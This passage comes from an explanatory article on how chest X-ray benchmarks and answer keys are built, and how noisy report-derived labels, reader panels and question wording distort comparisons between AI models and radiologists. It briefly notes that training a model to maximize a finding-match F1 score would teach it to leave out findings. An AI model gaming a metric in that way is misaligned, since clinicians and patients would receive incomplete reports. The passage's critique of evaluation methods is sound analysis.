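| Lung cancer | 15% / 30% | 30% / 40% |
| All images | 52% / 59% | 49% / 50% |

The totals make the datasets look worse than they are, because rare labels count as much as common ones. If we weight each label by how often it occurs in the versions of the datasets that Rafferty and Rajan prepared for their other experiments, agreement rises to 69% and 73% for MIMIC-CXR, and to 55% and 57% for CheXpert. Renaming also partly explains the lung cancer row. Neither dataset has a label for lung cancer, so Rafferty and Rajan used "lung lesion" on a radiologist's advice. A harmless nodule is a lung lesion but not a cancer, so the auditors would have been right to reject the lung cancer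 label for it.

The results for pneumonia and pneumothorax are harder to excuse. If the auditors were right, a perfect model would match only 40% to 45% of the positive pneumonia labels in MIMIC-CXR and 15% to 35% of those in CheXpert. These percentages are rough because each comes from only 20 images.

Rafferty and Rajan also looked up the original report for every image whose label was rejected by at least one auditor. The report supported the auditors in 61 MIMIC-CXR cases and 64 CheXpert cases, and the label in only 8 and 5, respectively. In most cases, the original radiologist and the auditors agreed, and the software had misread the report. For example, the program labeled one image as showing pneumonia, although the report, on a patient with lymphoma and a fever, concludes that there is "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". (Some of the published counts don't add up, but the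 discrepancies are too small to matter here. The MIMIC-CXR categories, for example, sum to 74 cases, although the paper gives the total as 71.)

This seems to contradict *VisualCheXbert*, where the software did about as well as radiologists reading the same reports. But the auditors mostly examined positive labels, so they could detect findings that the software had wrongly added but had little chance of detecting findings that the reports had left out. They could detect omissions only in the 20 images per dataset labeled "no finding". They rejected that label for 15% to 25% of those images, most often because they saw an enlarged heart or an effusion. Wrongly added findings and omissions are probably both common.

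The auditors also disagreed with each other about whether to accept the label on about 20% of the images. In most of these cases, one accepted the label and the other saw nothing abnormal or couldn't make out the finding. Rafferty and Rajan attribute this to image quality. Most public datasets contain much lower-resolution copies of the original images, which can hide small nodules and fine markings. A model that receives the same copy shares this disadvantage, which the radiologist who wrote the report did not have.

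Better labeling software can fix only part of the problem. *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* tests a labeler built on a large language model against 687 MIMIC-CXR reports that two radiologists had labeled by hand. A labeler with a perfect score on this test would have avoided most of the errors in Rafferty and Rajan's audit, but it couldn't recover a finding that the radiologist never wrote down. The ChestX-ray14 reports are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the extraction and have to reread the images instead. According to *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, a board of radiologists did this for 30,000 of the images, looking for opacities that suggested pneumonia. The paper uses the original labels as realistic bad data for testing methods of finding errors.

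A model could also gain points by recognizing which hospital an image came from. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to identify the source of an image among these three collections and a Spanish one, PadChest. Its overall sensitivity was 98.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. It presumably relied on text markers, scanner settings and processing, which are unrelated to disease.

### Several readers

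Developers who want a better key usually have several radiologists read each image again. The test set for *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* has 420 images from ChestX-ray14, and its key is the majority vote of three chest specialists. In *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko (2019) had eight annotators label CheXpert's 500-image test set and used the majority vote of five of them as the correct answer. The annotators agreed more than 90% of the time on pneumothorax, but their agreement on pneumonia and consolidation was low. A score on these 500 images therefore means something different from a score on the software's labels, although people may call both "CheXpert".

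The largest effort of this kind comes from Vietnam. *An Accurate and Explainable Deep Learning System Improves Interobserver Agreement* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes how 17 radiologists, each with at least ten years of experience, labeled more than 54,000 radiographs from two Hanoi hospitals. Three readers independently labeled each development image, and five reached a consensus on each of the 3,000 validation images. The public part of this collection is called *VinDr-CXR*. Of its 28 labels, 22 are for findings, which readers mark with a box, and the other six record an overall diagnostic impression, such as pneumonia or tuberculosis.

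Even so, the list has separate labels for lung opacity, infiltration and consolidation, which overlap. When three radiologists from one of the hospitals read 200 images without AI, kappa was 0.07 for lung opacity, 0.38 for infiltration and 0.39 for consolidation. It was 0.63 for pneumonia, the diagnosis that many of these findings would have led to.

*Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme* found the reverse among six radiologists labeling 100 images. Broad, descriptive labels had the highest positive agreement, and less experienced readers struggled with specific, interpretive ones. The results may differ because a broad label works well only if the list has no near-synonyms for it, and the *VinDr-CXR* list has several.

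Keys that include locations also need a rule for how closely a model's mark must match the reader's. Pham and colleagues required the two boxes to overlap by more than 40%. *Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs* counted a mark as correct if it shared a single pixel with the readers' annotation. The same model could get very different scores under the two rules.

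#### Discussion between readers

A majority vote discards a finding that only one of three readers notices, even if the others would accept it once they saw it. Adjudication is meant to recover such findings. Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues (2019), in *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models*, used it to label two test sets, one of 1,818 images from an Indian hospital network and one of 1,962 from ChestX-ray14. Steiner and Shetty (2019) explain the procedure in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*. Three radiologists reviewed each image and discussed any disagreements online. The discussions were anonymous so that no one would defer to a senior or forceful colleague. The panel often recorded a difficult finding that only one member had noticed at first.

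The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports in *AI Improves Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2019) that consensus rose from just over 41% after the first reading to almost 97% after adjudication. This increase is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the purpose of the discussion was to reach agreement, and three people can talk one another into a mistake. A better test is whether a second panel, working separately, reaches the same answers.

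Duggan and colleagues ran that test by having two panels of three board-certified radiologists read the same images. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa.

| Finding | Two individual readers | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, yes if any reader says yes | Two panels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
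| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Edema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Most of the improvement came from having three readers instead of one. Discussion then improved agreement substantially on fractures and edema, changed it little on airspace opacity, enlarged hearts and pneumothorax, and slightly reduced it on nodules. The second panel had begun recording doubtful nodules as "hedge" instead of absent, and Duggan and colleagues counted a hedge as present.

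The reasons for disagreement explain some of this pattern. Readers who had missed a fracture nearly always accepted it once a colleague pointed it out, so counting every fracture that anyone reported worked as well as discussing them. In one dispute over an enlarged heart, a dissenter measured the heart against the chest and convinced the other two. No such measurement could settle disputes over edema, most of which ended with the panel deciding that it was absent.

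Discussion changed many labels even where it didn't bring the panels closer to agreement. In the first panel, the number of positive images fell by 6% for edema and rose by 8% to 66% for the other findings. With a 66% rise, the sensitivity of a model that detected all of the original positives and none of the added ones would drop from 100% to 60%. The second panel ended up with 25 to 66 more positive images than the first for every finding except fracture. In one case, the panels discussed the same possible pneumothorax and reached opposite conclusions.

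The panelists had no clinical information and no specialist training in chest imaging. Readers with that training might agree more. Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans, so they could not tell which panel was closer to the truth.

#### Panels tested against proven cancers

Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, collected radiographs from 50 patients with lung cancer confirmed by pathology and 50 people whose CT scans were normal. Ten chest radiologists read the images, and the researchers combined their answers into several answer keys. Another ten radiologists then read the same images, and the researchers scored them against each key.

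| Answer key | Share of cancers the key included | Radiologists' measured sensitivity | Radiologists' measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology and CT | 100% | 66.4% | 94.2% |
| Most experienced expert | 70.2% | 77.3% | 88.2% |
| Majority of seven experts | 68.8% | 83.8% | 87.9% |
| Consensus of two experts | 62.2% | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Consensus of three experts | 60.4% | 84.8% | 84.9% |
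| Latent class model of all ten experts | 72.6% | 83.2% | 89.6% |

Every expert key omitted more than a quarter of the cancers. Adding experts barely helped, since panels of three found 65.3% of the cancers by majority vote and panels of nine found 68.0%. If the experts' errors had been unrelated, the larger panels would have done much better. Eight of the 50 cancers were not visible on the radiograph, which accounts for about half of the 16 that a nine-person panel missed. The other missed cancers were visible, but most of the panel overlooked or dismissed them.

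The expert keys made the test radiologists look more sensitive and less specific than they were. A tumor that the experts missed counted as a normal image, so a radiologist who found it was marked as raising a false alarm. Sensitivity was measured only on the tumors that the experts had found, which tended to be the easy ones. When a finding is rare and the key contains many false alarms, readers instead look less sensitive than they are, as the earlier calculation for a reader with 95% specificity showed. Neither condition applied in Huh's study, where the experts raised almost no false alarms and half of the images showed cancer.

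The expert keys distorted the AI tool's scores in the same way. Depending on the key, the tool's sensitivity appeared 4 to 15 points too high and its specificity 10 to 18 points too low. The keys also understated how much the tool helped radiologists. With its help, the test radiologists' true sensitivity rose by 6.4 points, but a majority-vote key showed a gain of only 2.8.

The consensus keys did worse than the majority vote. Discussion may make readers too cautious, but each consensus came from one small group at one institution, so the difference could be due to the particular readers. The study also used an artificial mixture of images. Its healthy subjects had no old scars or infections that could pass for cancer, so a panel reading ordinary hospital films would probably raise more false alarms.

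### Readers assisted by AI

Reading every image several times takes a lot of expert time, so some developers now show radiologists a suggested answer to accept or correct. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) describes REVEAL-CXR, a benchmark for which the RSNA used this method.

Wei and colleagues started with 13,735 radiographs and reports that had never been public. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from each report, and a smaller language model sorted them into 12 labels. The team then picked 1,000 images that varied in how many labels they had. Seventeen specialists in heart and chest imaging, from four countries, reviewed the images, with three assigned to each. They saw the image and the suggested labels but not the report or one another's answers, and chose "agree all", "agree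 mostly" or "disagree". The specialists didn't use the last two consistently, so the team merged them.

For 619 of the 1,000 images, most of the reviewers did not fully accept the suggested labels. The team drew the benchmark from the other 381. They kept all 123 that had a less common finding, added the 77 with the most findings, and split these 200 images into a public half and a secret half that the RSNA uses to test models.

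#### The agreement figures

Wei and colleagues report a kappa of 0.62 for whether the reviewers accepted the labels. For individual findings, most kappas were about 0.75 to 0.81, but the kappa for airspace opacity was only 0.48. These figures compare each reviewer with the majority of three, which includes that reviewer's own vote, so they overstate how much the reviewers agreed.

To see the size of the effect, suppose three people answered yes or no by tossing coins, without looking at the images. Each would match the majority of the three 75% of the time, because a person is outvoted only when both of the others give the opposite answer. Each person's kappa with that majority would be 0.5.

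The reported kappa of 0.62 compares individual reviewers with the majority of three, but we can use it to estimate how often two reviewers agreed with each other. When three reviewers split two to one, one of them differs from the majority, but two of the three possible pairs disagree. Pairs therefore disagree twice as often as a reviewer differs from the majority. With 38% of label sets accepted, two reviewers would have agreed about 60% to 65% of the time, with a kappa of only about 0.2 to 0.25. Agreement was this low partly because reviewers had to reject a whole set over one doubtful label, so these figures are a poor measure of agreement on any single finding.

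The final 200 images are more reliably labeled than that, because at least two of three specialists endorsed every label on each. But the benchmark leaves out most of the images that specialists disagreed about and all those on which the language models' labels needed correcting, so a model's score on it can't be read as an estimate of its accuracy in a hospital. The score is also imprecise. On 100 images, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and some findings, such as hiatal hernia, appear in fewer than ten of the 200 images.

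#### Why help can raise agreement but not accuracy

Radiologists who see the same suggestion tend to move toward it, whether or not it is right. Suppose three radiologists and an AI tool each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with unrelated errors, and each radiologist then adopts the tool's answer on a random half of the images.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each radiologist | 80% | 80% |
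| Agreement between two radiologists | 68% | 76% |
| Accuracy of the majority of three | 90% | 85% |
| Tool's score on the majority key | 74% | 91% |
| Perfect model's score on the majority key | 90% | 85% |

The radiologists agree more but are no more accurate, and their majority vote becomes less accurate because they now share the tool's errors. The tool also scores higher against that vote than a perfect model would. Another model that tends to make the same errors, perhaps a later version from the same company, would get some of this advantage too.

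Real radiologists don't copy suggestions at random. If they accept suggestions mostly when they're correct, accuracy rises along with agreement, as it did for the test radiologists in Huh's study. But higher agreement alone doesn't show whether accuracy has risen.

Pham and colleagues measured only agreement. Six radiologists, three at each of the two Hanoi hospitals, each read 200 radiographs unaided and then again with boxes showing what the AI had detected. Kappa among the radiologists rose from 0.53 to 0.55 at one hospital and from 0.40 to 0.42 at the other. Their agreement with the AI rose more, by 0.033 on average, compared with 0.015 for their agreement with one another. At the first hospital, agreement rose for pneumonia (from 0.63 to 0.71) but fell slightly for lung tumors (from 0.55 to 0.52).

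The study had no reference standard, so it does not show whether the radiologists became more accurate or adopted some of the AI's mistakes. No group reread the images without AI, so the effect of a second look alone is unknown. The shifts were small, but the radiologists were experienced and had formed an opinion before they saw the AI's suggestion. People who see the suggestion first, as the reviewers of REVEAL-CXR did, may rely on it more.

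REVEAL-CXR has some protection against this problem. Its language models took their suggestions from the radiology reports, not the images, so the suggestions reflected what the original radiologist had noticed, possibly with the help of the patient's history or an earlier film. A reviewer who overlooked a hernia and then accepted it from the list may well have corrected a real omission. The reviewers also rejected suggestions often enough to show that they weren't simply approving them. The remaining risk is a plausible-looking error, such as a finding that the report omitted and two hurried reviewers didn't think to add. A tested model could also have a small advantage if it sorts findings into the 12 labels the way the two language models did.

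### Whole reports as answer keys

For models that write reports, the answer key is often the original report. Two radiologists can describe the same image differently without either being wrong. They may mention different findings, or one may call a heart "top-normal" where the other calls it normal.

The radiologist who wrote the report may also have had information that the model lacks. The report on the patient with lymphoma, for example, describes a tube under the skin and the bulky tissue in the center of the chest as unchanged, and attributes the bulk to the known cancer. The current image alone can't be used to tell whether anything has changed. If a model given only that image correctly described the bulk and suggested lymphoma as one possible cause, its draft would still differ from the key.

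The simplest scoring programs count the words or phrases that two texts share. "The heart is enlarged" and "Cardiomegaly is present" mean the same thing but share only the word "is". "There is a pneumothorax" and "There is no pneumothorax" differ by one word and mean the opposite. A model can score well on these programs by reproducing the stock sentences that fill most normal reports.

Other programs extract the findings from both texts and compare the lists, so their scores depend much less on wording. The scores still drop when the writers chose to mention different findings. Suppose an image shows an effusion, an enlarged heart, a band of collapsed lung, an old rib fracture and a winding aorta. One radiologist reports the first three. Another reports the effusion, the heart, the fracture and the aorta. Both reports are accurate, but they share only two findings, so the second has an F1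 of 0.57 against the first.

| Findings in the draft | F1 against the first radiologist's report |
|---|---|
| Effusion, enlarged heart, fracture, aorta (the second radiologist's report) | 0.57 |
| All five | 0.75 |
| Effusion and enlarged heart only | 0.80 |

The draft with only two findings scores higher than the complete one. Training a model to maximize this score would teach it to leave out whatever radiologists often leave out.

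Extraction programs also make errors. If a program misreads a stock phrase such as "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" as a case of pneumonia, it will do so in both reports and credit the model with matching a finding that neither contains. A model that worded the same conclusion differently would not get that credit.

The human readers in CheXthought mentioned only 37% to 83% of what the original reports recorded, depending on the finding. So a model that repeats 60% of a report's findings may be doing about as well as another radiologist would.

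Radiologists can grade the drafts by counting false statements and omissions and judging how serious each one is. This avoids the problems with wording, but radiologists judge severity differently, so one grader's error count is still a single opinion. Radiologists barely agreed when they scored discrepancies on the RADPEER scale, and the specialists who reviewed REVEAL-CXR did not consistently separate "agree mostly" from "disagree".

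The grader also needs to see the image. Someone who compares only the two texts will mark a true finding as made up if the original radiologist left it out. A grader who has the image can check for the finding, but may miss a faint nodule for the same reasons the original radiologist did.

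## What does a comparison with radiologists show?

Two prominent claims that AI models had beaten radiologists, from 2017 and 2025, used radiologists' readings as the answer key. A model can match those readings without detecting more than radiologists do. Laboratory tests and CT scans allow a stricter check, and the results differ greatly between specialized software and general-purpose VLMs.

### CheXNet

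Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) reported in *CheXNet* that their program detects pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". CheXNet is a neural network that takes a frontal chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia. It handles no text, so it is not a vision-language model (VLM). The team trained it on 98,637 images from ChestX-ray14, using labels that software had extracted from the original radiology reports.

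Four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience labeled 420 other images from the collection without any information about the patients. The team had no CT scans or cultures to show which labels were correct, so it treated each reader's labels as the correct answers when scoring the others. It scored CheXNet against each of the four radiologists and averaged the F1 scores, then did the same for each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet. CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387, although one of them scored 0.442.

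F1 is the same as positive agreement, so these figures show how closely the readers resembled one another. They also reveal something Rajpurkar and colleagues did not report, which is how well the radiologists agreed among themselves. Each radiologist's score averages three pairings with colleagues and one with CheXNet. The four scores add up to 1.546, and removing CheXNet's share leaves the average for two radiologists:

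$$\frac{4 \times 1.546 - 4 \times 0.435}{12} \approx 0.370$$

Including CheXNet's answers in the key used to score the radiologists raised their average from 0.370 to 0.387, so it was not unfair to them. The more serious problem is that CheXNet could outscore the radiologists just by agreeing with a typical radiologist more than two radiologists agree with each other. The earlier calculations showed that a model can do this by giving the most common answer, without detecting anything the radiologists miss.

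The difference was also small. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.005 to 0.084, and the team calculated it by resampling the images but not the radiologists. With four other radiologists, the result could have been reversed. The Stanford ML Group's project page describes a different scoring rule, which counts the majority vote of three radiologists as the correct answer.

Critics focused on the training labels. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, compared ChestX-ray14's labels with its images. The share of positive labels that were correct was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the dataset's documentation stated. The errors matter for CheXNet's separate results on all 14 findings, such as an AUC of 0.768 for pneumonia, because the team scored those results against the software's labels. They do not undermine the comparison with the four radiologists,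 who labeled the images for that test themselves.

However, the 14 labels in that comparison overlapped, as they did in CheXthought. In HackerNoon's *Will the computer see you now?*, a group of radiologists who discussed the paper pointed out that pneumonia is a subset of consolidation, which is a subset of infiltration. A reader who saw a dense patch and marked only "consolidation" counted as having found no pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge that a history of fever and cough would make "pneumonia" the appropriate word, but their readers did not have the patients' histories.

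In 2018 the same group scored its next model, CheXNeXt, and other radiologists against the majority vote of three chest specialists. The model did better than the radiologists on collapsed lung tissue and worse on enlarged hearts, emphysema and hiatal hernia. On the other ten findings, including pneumonia, the difference was not statistically significant.

### ReXVQA

Eight years after CheXNet, a group that again included Pranav Rajpurkar reported a similar result for a VLM. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four American health systems. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the radiologist's report on each study into bullet points, then wrote four-option questions from them. GPT-4o never received the X-rays, so the correct answer to each question comes from a single radiologist's report. More than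 70% of the questions ask which finding is present or absent, and most of the others ask for a likely diagnosis.

Pal and colleagues tested eight models on 41,007 questions that they keep private. Three people also answered a random sample of 200. Pal and colleagues call them radiology residents, who are still in training, in the abstract, but radiologists and experts elsewhere in the paper. MedGemma, a small medical VLM from Google, scored highest.

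| | Private test | Sample given to readers |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 65.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader 3 | – | 77.3% |
| Reader 2 | – | 69.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 66.6% | 66.2% |
| Reader 1 | – | 65.7% |
| Eagle2 | 64.4% | 64.1% |
| Phi-3.5 | 47.5% | 37.9% |
| LLaVA | 26.6% | 24.8% |

The percentages fit 198 questions, not 200. MedGemma answered 166 correctly, and the best reader answered 153. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 point in the reader's favor to 14 points in MedGemma's. Comparing their answers question by question might narrow this interval. MedGemma's lead over the other two readers is too large to be due to chance.

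The sample looks odd. Qwen2.5-VL scored 12 points higher on it than on the private test, and Phi-3.5 scored 10 points lower. A random sample of this size would rarely produce either gap by chance. An unusual mix of question types can't easily explain both gaps, because both models did well on questions about absent findings and badly on questions about present ones. MedGemma's score barely changed, so the oddity may not affect the main result, but it is a reason to repeat the study.

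#### Did MedGemma see more?

MedGemma may read X-rays better than the residents did. Google pre-trained its image encoder on medical images, including chest X-rays. MedGemma's lead over the other models was largest on questions about which finding is present, where it scored 85% and the next best model scored 62%.

The model may instead be better at predicting what radiologists write. For example, it may have learned from many reports that radiologists often call a slightly enlarged heart normal. A resident who calls the same heart abnormal would lose points. MedGemma scored 97% on questions about the heart, even though radiologists often disagree about whether a heart is enlarged. Most of those questions must have been easy, either because the heart was plainly normal or because the options made the answer obvious.

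The residents may also have had trouble with ambiguous questions. Radiologists who reviewed 120 early examples found that 10.8% had more than one valid answer, most often because the question asked which finding was absent. If a report rules out a pneumothorax and doesn't mention the ribs, "pneumothorax" and "rib fracture" could both be correct, but the answer key includes only "pneumothorax". Pal and colleagues rewrote their instructions to GPT-4o and say that a later study of 300 questions found only two errors. In another check of 200 questions, reviewers found one whose content did not fit the X-ray. However, those reviewers judged whether a proposed answer fitted, and people are more likely to accept a plausible answer than to come up with it themselves.

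Pal and colleagues found that the residents agreed strongly with one another and less with the models, with kappas between residents and models typically from 0.3 to 0.5. If everyone's errors had been unrelated, two residents would have chosen the same option on about 53% of the questions, and a resident and MedGemma on about 61%, because that pair would more often both have been right. The residents must therefore have departed from the answer key in the same ways, rather than simply making more random mistakes than MedGemma. They could have missed the same faint findings, seen things the report omitted, or understood the questions differently from GPT-4o.

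Two changes to the test would help separate these possibilities. Researchers could keep the questions but take the correct answers from CT scans, for findings that CT shows reliably. They could also keep the original answer key but ask about each finding in plain words, such as "Is there fluid around the left lung?"

| If MedGemma's lead came mainly from | With answers from CT | With plain questions |
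|---|---|---|
| Better perception | The lead stays | The lead stays |
| Knowing what reports mention | The lead shrinks | The lead stays |
| Confusing questions | The lead stays | The lead shrinks |

A panel could also reread the images on which all three residents chose the same "wrong" option, without knowing who gave which answer. That would cost far less than scanning patients, though the panel might repeat the residents' mistakes.

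#### MedGemma on other tests

Results from tests with plainer questions count against the idea that MedGemma sees more than radiologists do. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked yes-or-no questions about 200 X-rays, half of which showed the finding in question. Two board-certified radiologists scored 86% and 82%. Eight AI systems, including the newer MedGemma-1.5-4B, scored between 50% and 73%. (Two of the eight received no image, for comparison.)

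The systems that used the image detected findings about as often as the radiologists did, but lost points mainly by answering yes to 40% to 49% of the images without the finding. A comparison with people can miss this fault if every image in the test is positive. Lotfinia and colleagues gave three radiologists a second set of 80 X-rays, all of which showed the finding, and the radiologists scored 59%, 74% and 81%. A model called LLaVA-Med scored 100% because it answered yes to everything.

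This key was also imperfect. Its labels for absent findings were based on reports, and the two radiologists agreed on only 81% of the 200 images. Still, each radiologist matched the key at least as often as they matched each other. Every system scored at least nine points below the lower-scoring radiologist on the images that both answered. Errors in the key could produce that gap only if they strongly favored the radiologists.

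Exams for human radiologists give a similar result. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) tested models on 70 papers in the style of the British radiology fellowship exam, which covers much more than the chest. None of the general-purpose or MedGemma models passed any of them. The developers were promoting their own radiology model, and for the exam's case questions they used estimated pass marks well above the roughly 50% that their own radiologists would have required. The result is therefore better evidence that these models fall short of a high standard than of how far they are from an ordinary radiologist.

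### Tuberculosis software and sputum tests

Tuberculosis is a better test of whether software can outperform radiologists, because a laboratory can check a patient's sputum for the bacterium. *Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting* (Qin et al., 2021) studied 23,954 people who came to three screening centers in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Everyone had a chest X-ray and a sputum test that detects the bacterium's DNA. Three radiologists and five commercial programs read the X-rays.

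All five programs predicted the sputum result significantly better than the radiologists did. The programs' AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.91. Two programs met the World Health Organization's target for a test used to decide who needs further testing, which is a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 70%.

No radiologist supplied the answers used for scoring, so copying radiologists' habits could not explain the programs' advantage. The result also bears on the image limit, because a program's accuracy on new patients, measured against a sound reference standard, sets a minimum for the information in the images. The Dhaka X-rays must have held at least enough information about the sputum result for an AUC of 0.91, however the radiologists read them. Agreement among the three radiologists could not have revealed this, since they would have agreed just as often if they had all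 overlooked the same signs.

The finding has limits. Sputum tests miss some people with tuberculosis, and the programs did worse in people over 60 and in those who had had the disease before. The group of radiologists was small, so the study does not rule out that other radiologists could have matched the software. The programs also do one narrow task, so their success does not mean that a VLM, which answers questions about anything in the image, would do as well.

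Neural networks can also predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists do not try to do and clinical experts cannot do. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks that achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays. The team could not explain the result by differences in body size or disease. The study shows that X-rays can contain information no human reader uses, but it does not show that this information would help to diagnose disease. The information may do harm, since a model could use race as a shortcut instead of detecting the disease itself.

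### Lung nodules confirmed by CT

VLMs have done far worse than the tuberculosis programs in tests against evidence from outside the X-ray. In August 2026 the *American Journal of Roentgenology* published a test of six VLMs by researchers in Kobe and Zurich, which AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes in detail. The team used a public collection from the Japanese Society of Radiological Technology (JSRT), with 154 X-rays that each show one nodule and 93 that show none. CT scans had confirmed the nodules, which averaged 17 mm across.

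Five of the models received an instruction to write a concise report, with no mention of nodules, and the sixth received only the image. Two board-certified radiologists then decided whether each report described a nodule. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Nodules reported (of 154) | False alarms (of 93) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 17 | 0 | 55.5% |
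| MedGemma-4b-it | 8 | 0 | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 6 | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 42 | 27 | 49.1% |
| CheXpert Plus | 1 | 4 | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 12 | 11 | 48.0% |

LLaVA-Rad had the highest sensitivity, 27.3%, but it also reported nodules in 29% of the X-rays that had none. Its reports therefore gave no useful information about whether a nodule was there. The same is true of GPT-4o-mini, CheXpert Plus and Qwen3-VL, whose balanced accuracy was also no better than chance. RadVLM and MedGemma seldom mentioned a nodule but were right every time they did.

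The answer key came from CT, so errors in it can't explain these results. Radiologists could also detect nodules in these X-rays. *Development of a digital image database for chest radiographs with and without a lung nodule* (Shiraishi, Katsuragawa and colleagues, 2000) reports that 20 radiologists rated the same 247 X-rays when the JSRT collection was new, with an average AUC of 0.833. A model that answers only yes or no has a single point on the ROC graph, and joining that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners with straight lines gives an area equal to its balanced accuracy. By that rough measure, the best VLM scored 0.555.

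The comparison is unfair to the models because the 20 radiologists knew they were looking for nodules and could express slight suspicion, whereas the models had to mention a nodule unprompted. RadVLM and MedGemma may have been too cautious, and might have found more if asked directly. DQBM's *Vision-Language Models Miss Lung Nodules*, a summary from a University of Zurich research group, says that the team did not try to improve the prompts. However, the test may also have favored some models, because they could have seen the JSRT images during training.

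A general instruction is still a reasonable test, because a patient who uploads an X-ray to a chatbot, or a clinic that wants a draft report, will usually not know that there is a nodule to ask about. Better prompts are also less likely to improve LLaVA-Rad's results, since it mentioned nodules often enough but in the wrong patients.

MedGemma scored 89% on ReXVQA's multiple-choice questions about lung tumors, but when asked to write a report on the JSRT images, a model of the same name and size mentioned only 5% of the nodules. A multiple-choice question lists the possible findings and guarantees that one option is right, so the model never has to decide what to look for. With Lotfinia's yes-or-no questions, the models that used the images made the opposite error and reported findings that were not there. A model's accuracy in one of these formats is therefore a poor guide to how it would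 do in the others.

The six models are also small or old by 2026 standards, and the study included none of the leading general-purpose models. It had no human readers of its own and covered only one kind of finding, so it can't establish how VLMs in general compare with radiologists.

### RadLE

Researchers at Ashoka University in India have tested stronger models on harder cases. Their benchmark, Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), includes CT and MRI scans as well as X-rays, so its results apply only partly to chest X-rays. The first version, from September 2025, had 50 cases. Board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83% of them correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

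Two months later, the team tested a new Google model on the same cases with the same prompt. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 51% through the ordinary web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface. The model led the trainees by three points out of 50 in the web test, but its scores in the three later runs differed by as much as four points, so that lead could be due to chance. The improvement over GPT-5's 30% is much less likely to be due to chance.

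The gap on RadLE between trainees (45%) and qualified radiologists (83%) also matters for interpreting ReXVQA. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored above the trainees on RadLE but far below the qualified radiologists. ReXVQA's readers were also trainees, so MedGemma's result, even taken at face value, does not show that it outperforms fully trained radiologists.

RadLE 2.0, released in 2026, has 200 cases and a different scoring system. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists and AI models either give a diagnosis and rate their confidence from 0 to 4, or answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. The best of the 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

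These totals reflect confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose each case is worth 10 points and two readers both diagnose 120 of the 200 correctly with full confidence. The first is just as confident but wrong on the other 80 and ends up with 400 points. The second says "I don't know" on 40 of those 80 instead and ends up with 800. They are equally accurate, but the second is more useful to a doctor who has to decide when to seek another opinion.

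Much of the remaining gap between models and radiologists on RadLE 2.0 seems to be of this kind. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came first among the models and nearly matched the radiologists. Several models would have scored much higher if they had guessed less often. The open-weight and specialized medical models did especially badly because they attempted almost every case and were often confidently wrong.

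## How much of a score can a model get without the image?

A text-only baseline is the score of a model that receives the question but no image. On one large chest X-ray benchmark, this baseline is higher than the scores of people who looked at the X-rays. Matching or beating human readers on such a test therefore does not prove that a model can read an X-ray.

### How questions give away their answers

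Sometimes a question's wording reveals the answer. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), which introduced a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, gives examples from two older radiology benchmarks, VQA-RAD and SLAKE. Some of their questions mention the urinary or digestive system, which leaves only one possible organ. The new questions have fewer such cues, but a medical model still answered 9.4% of the open-ended ones correctly without the images. The model often answered "pneumonia" when a question mentioned the lung and "osteoarthritis" when it mentioned the knee.

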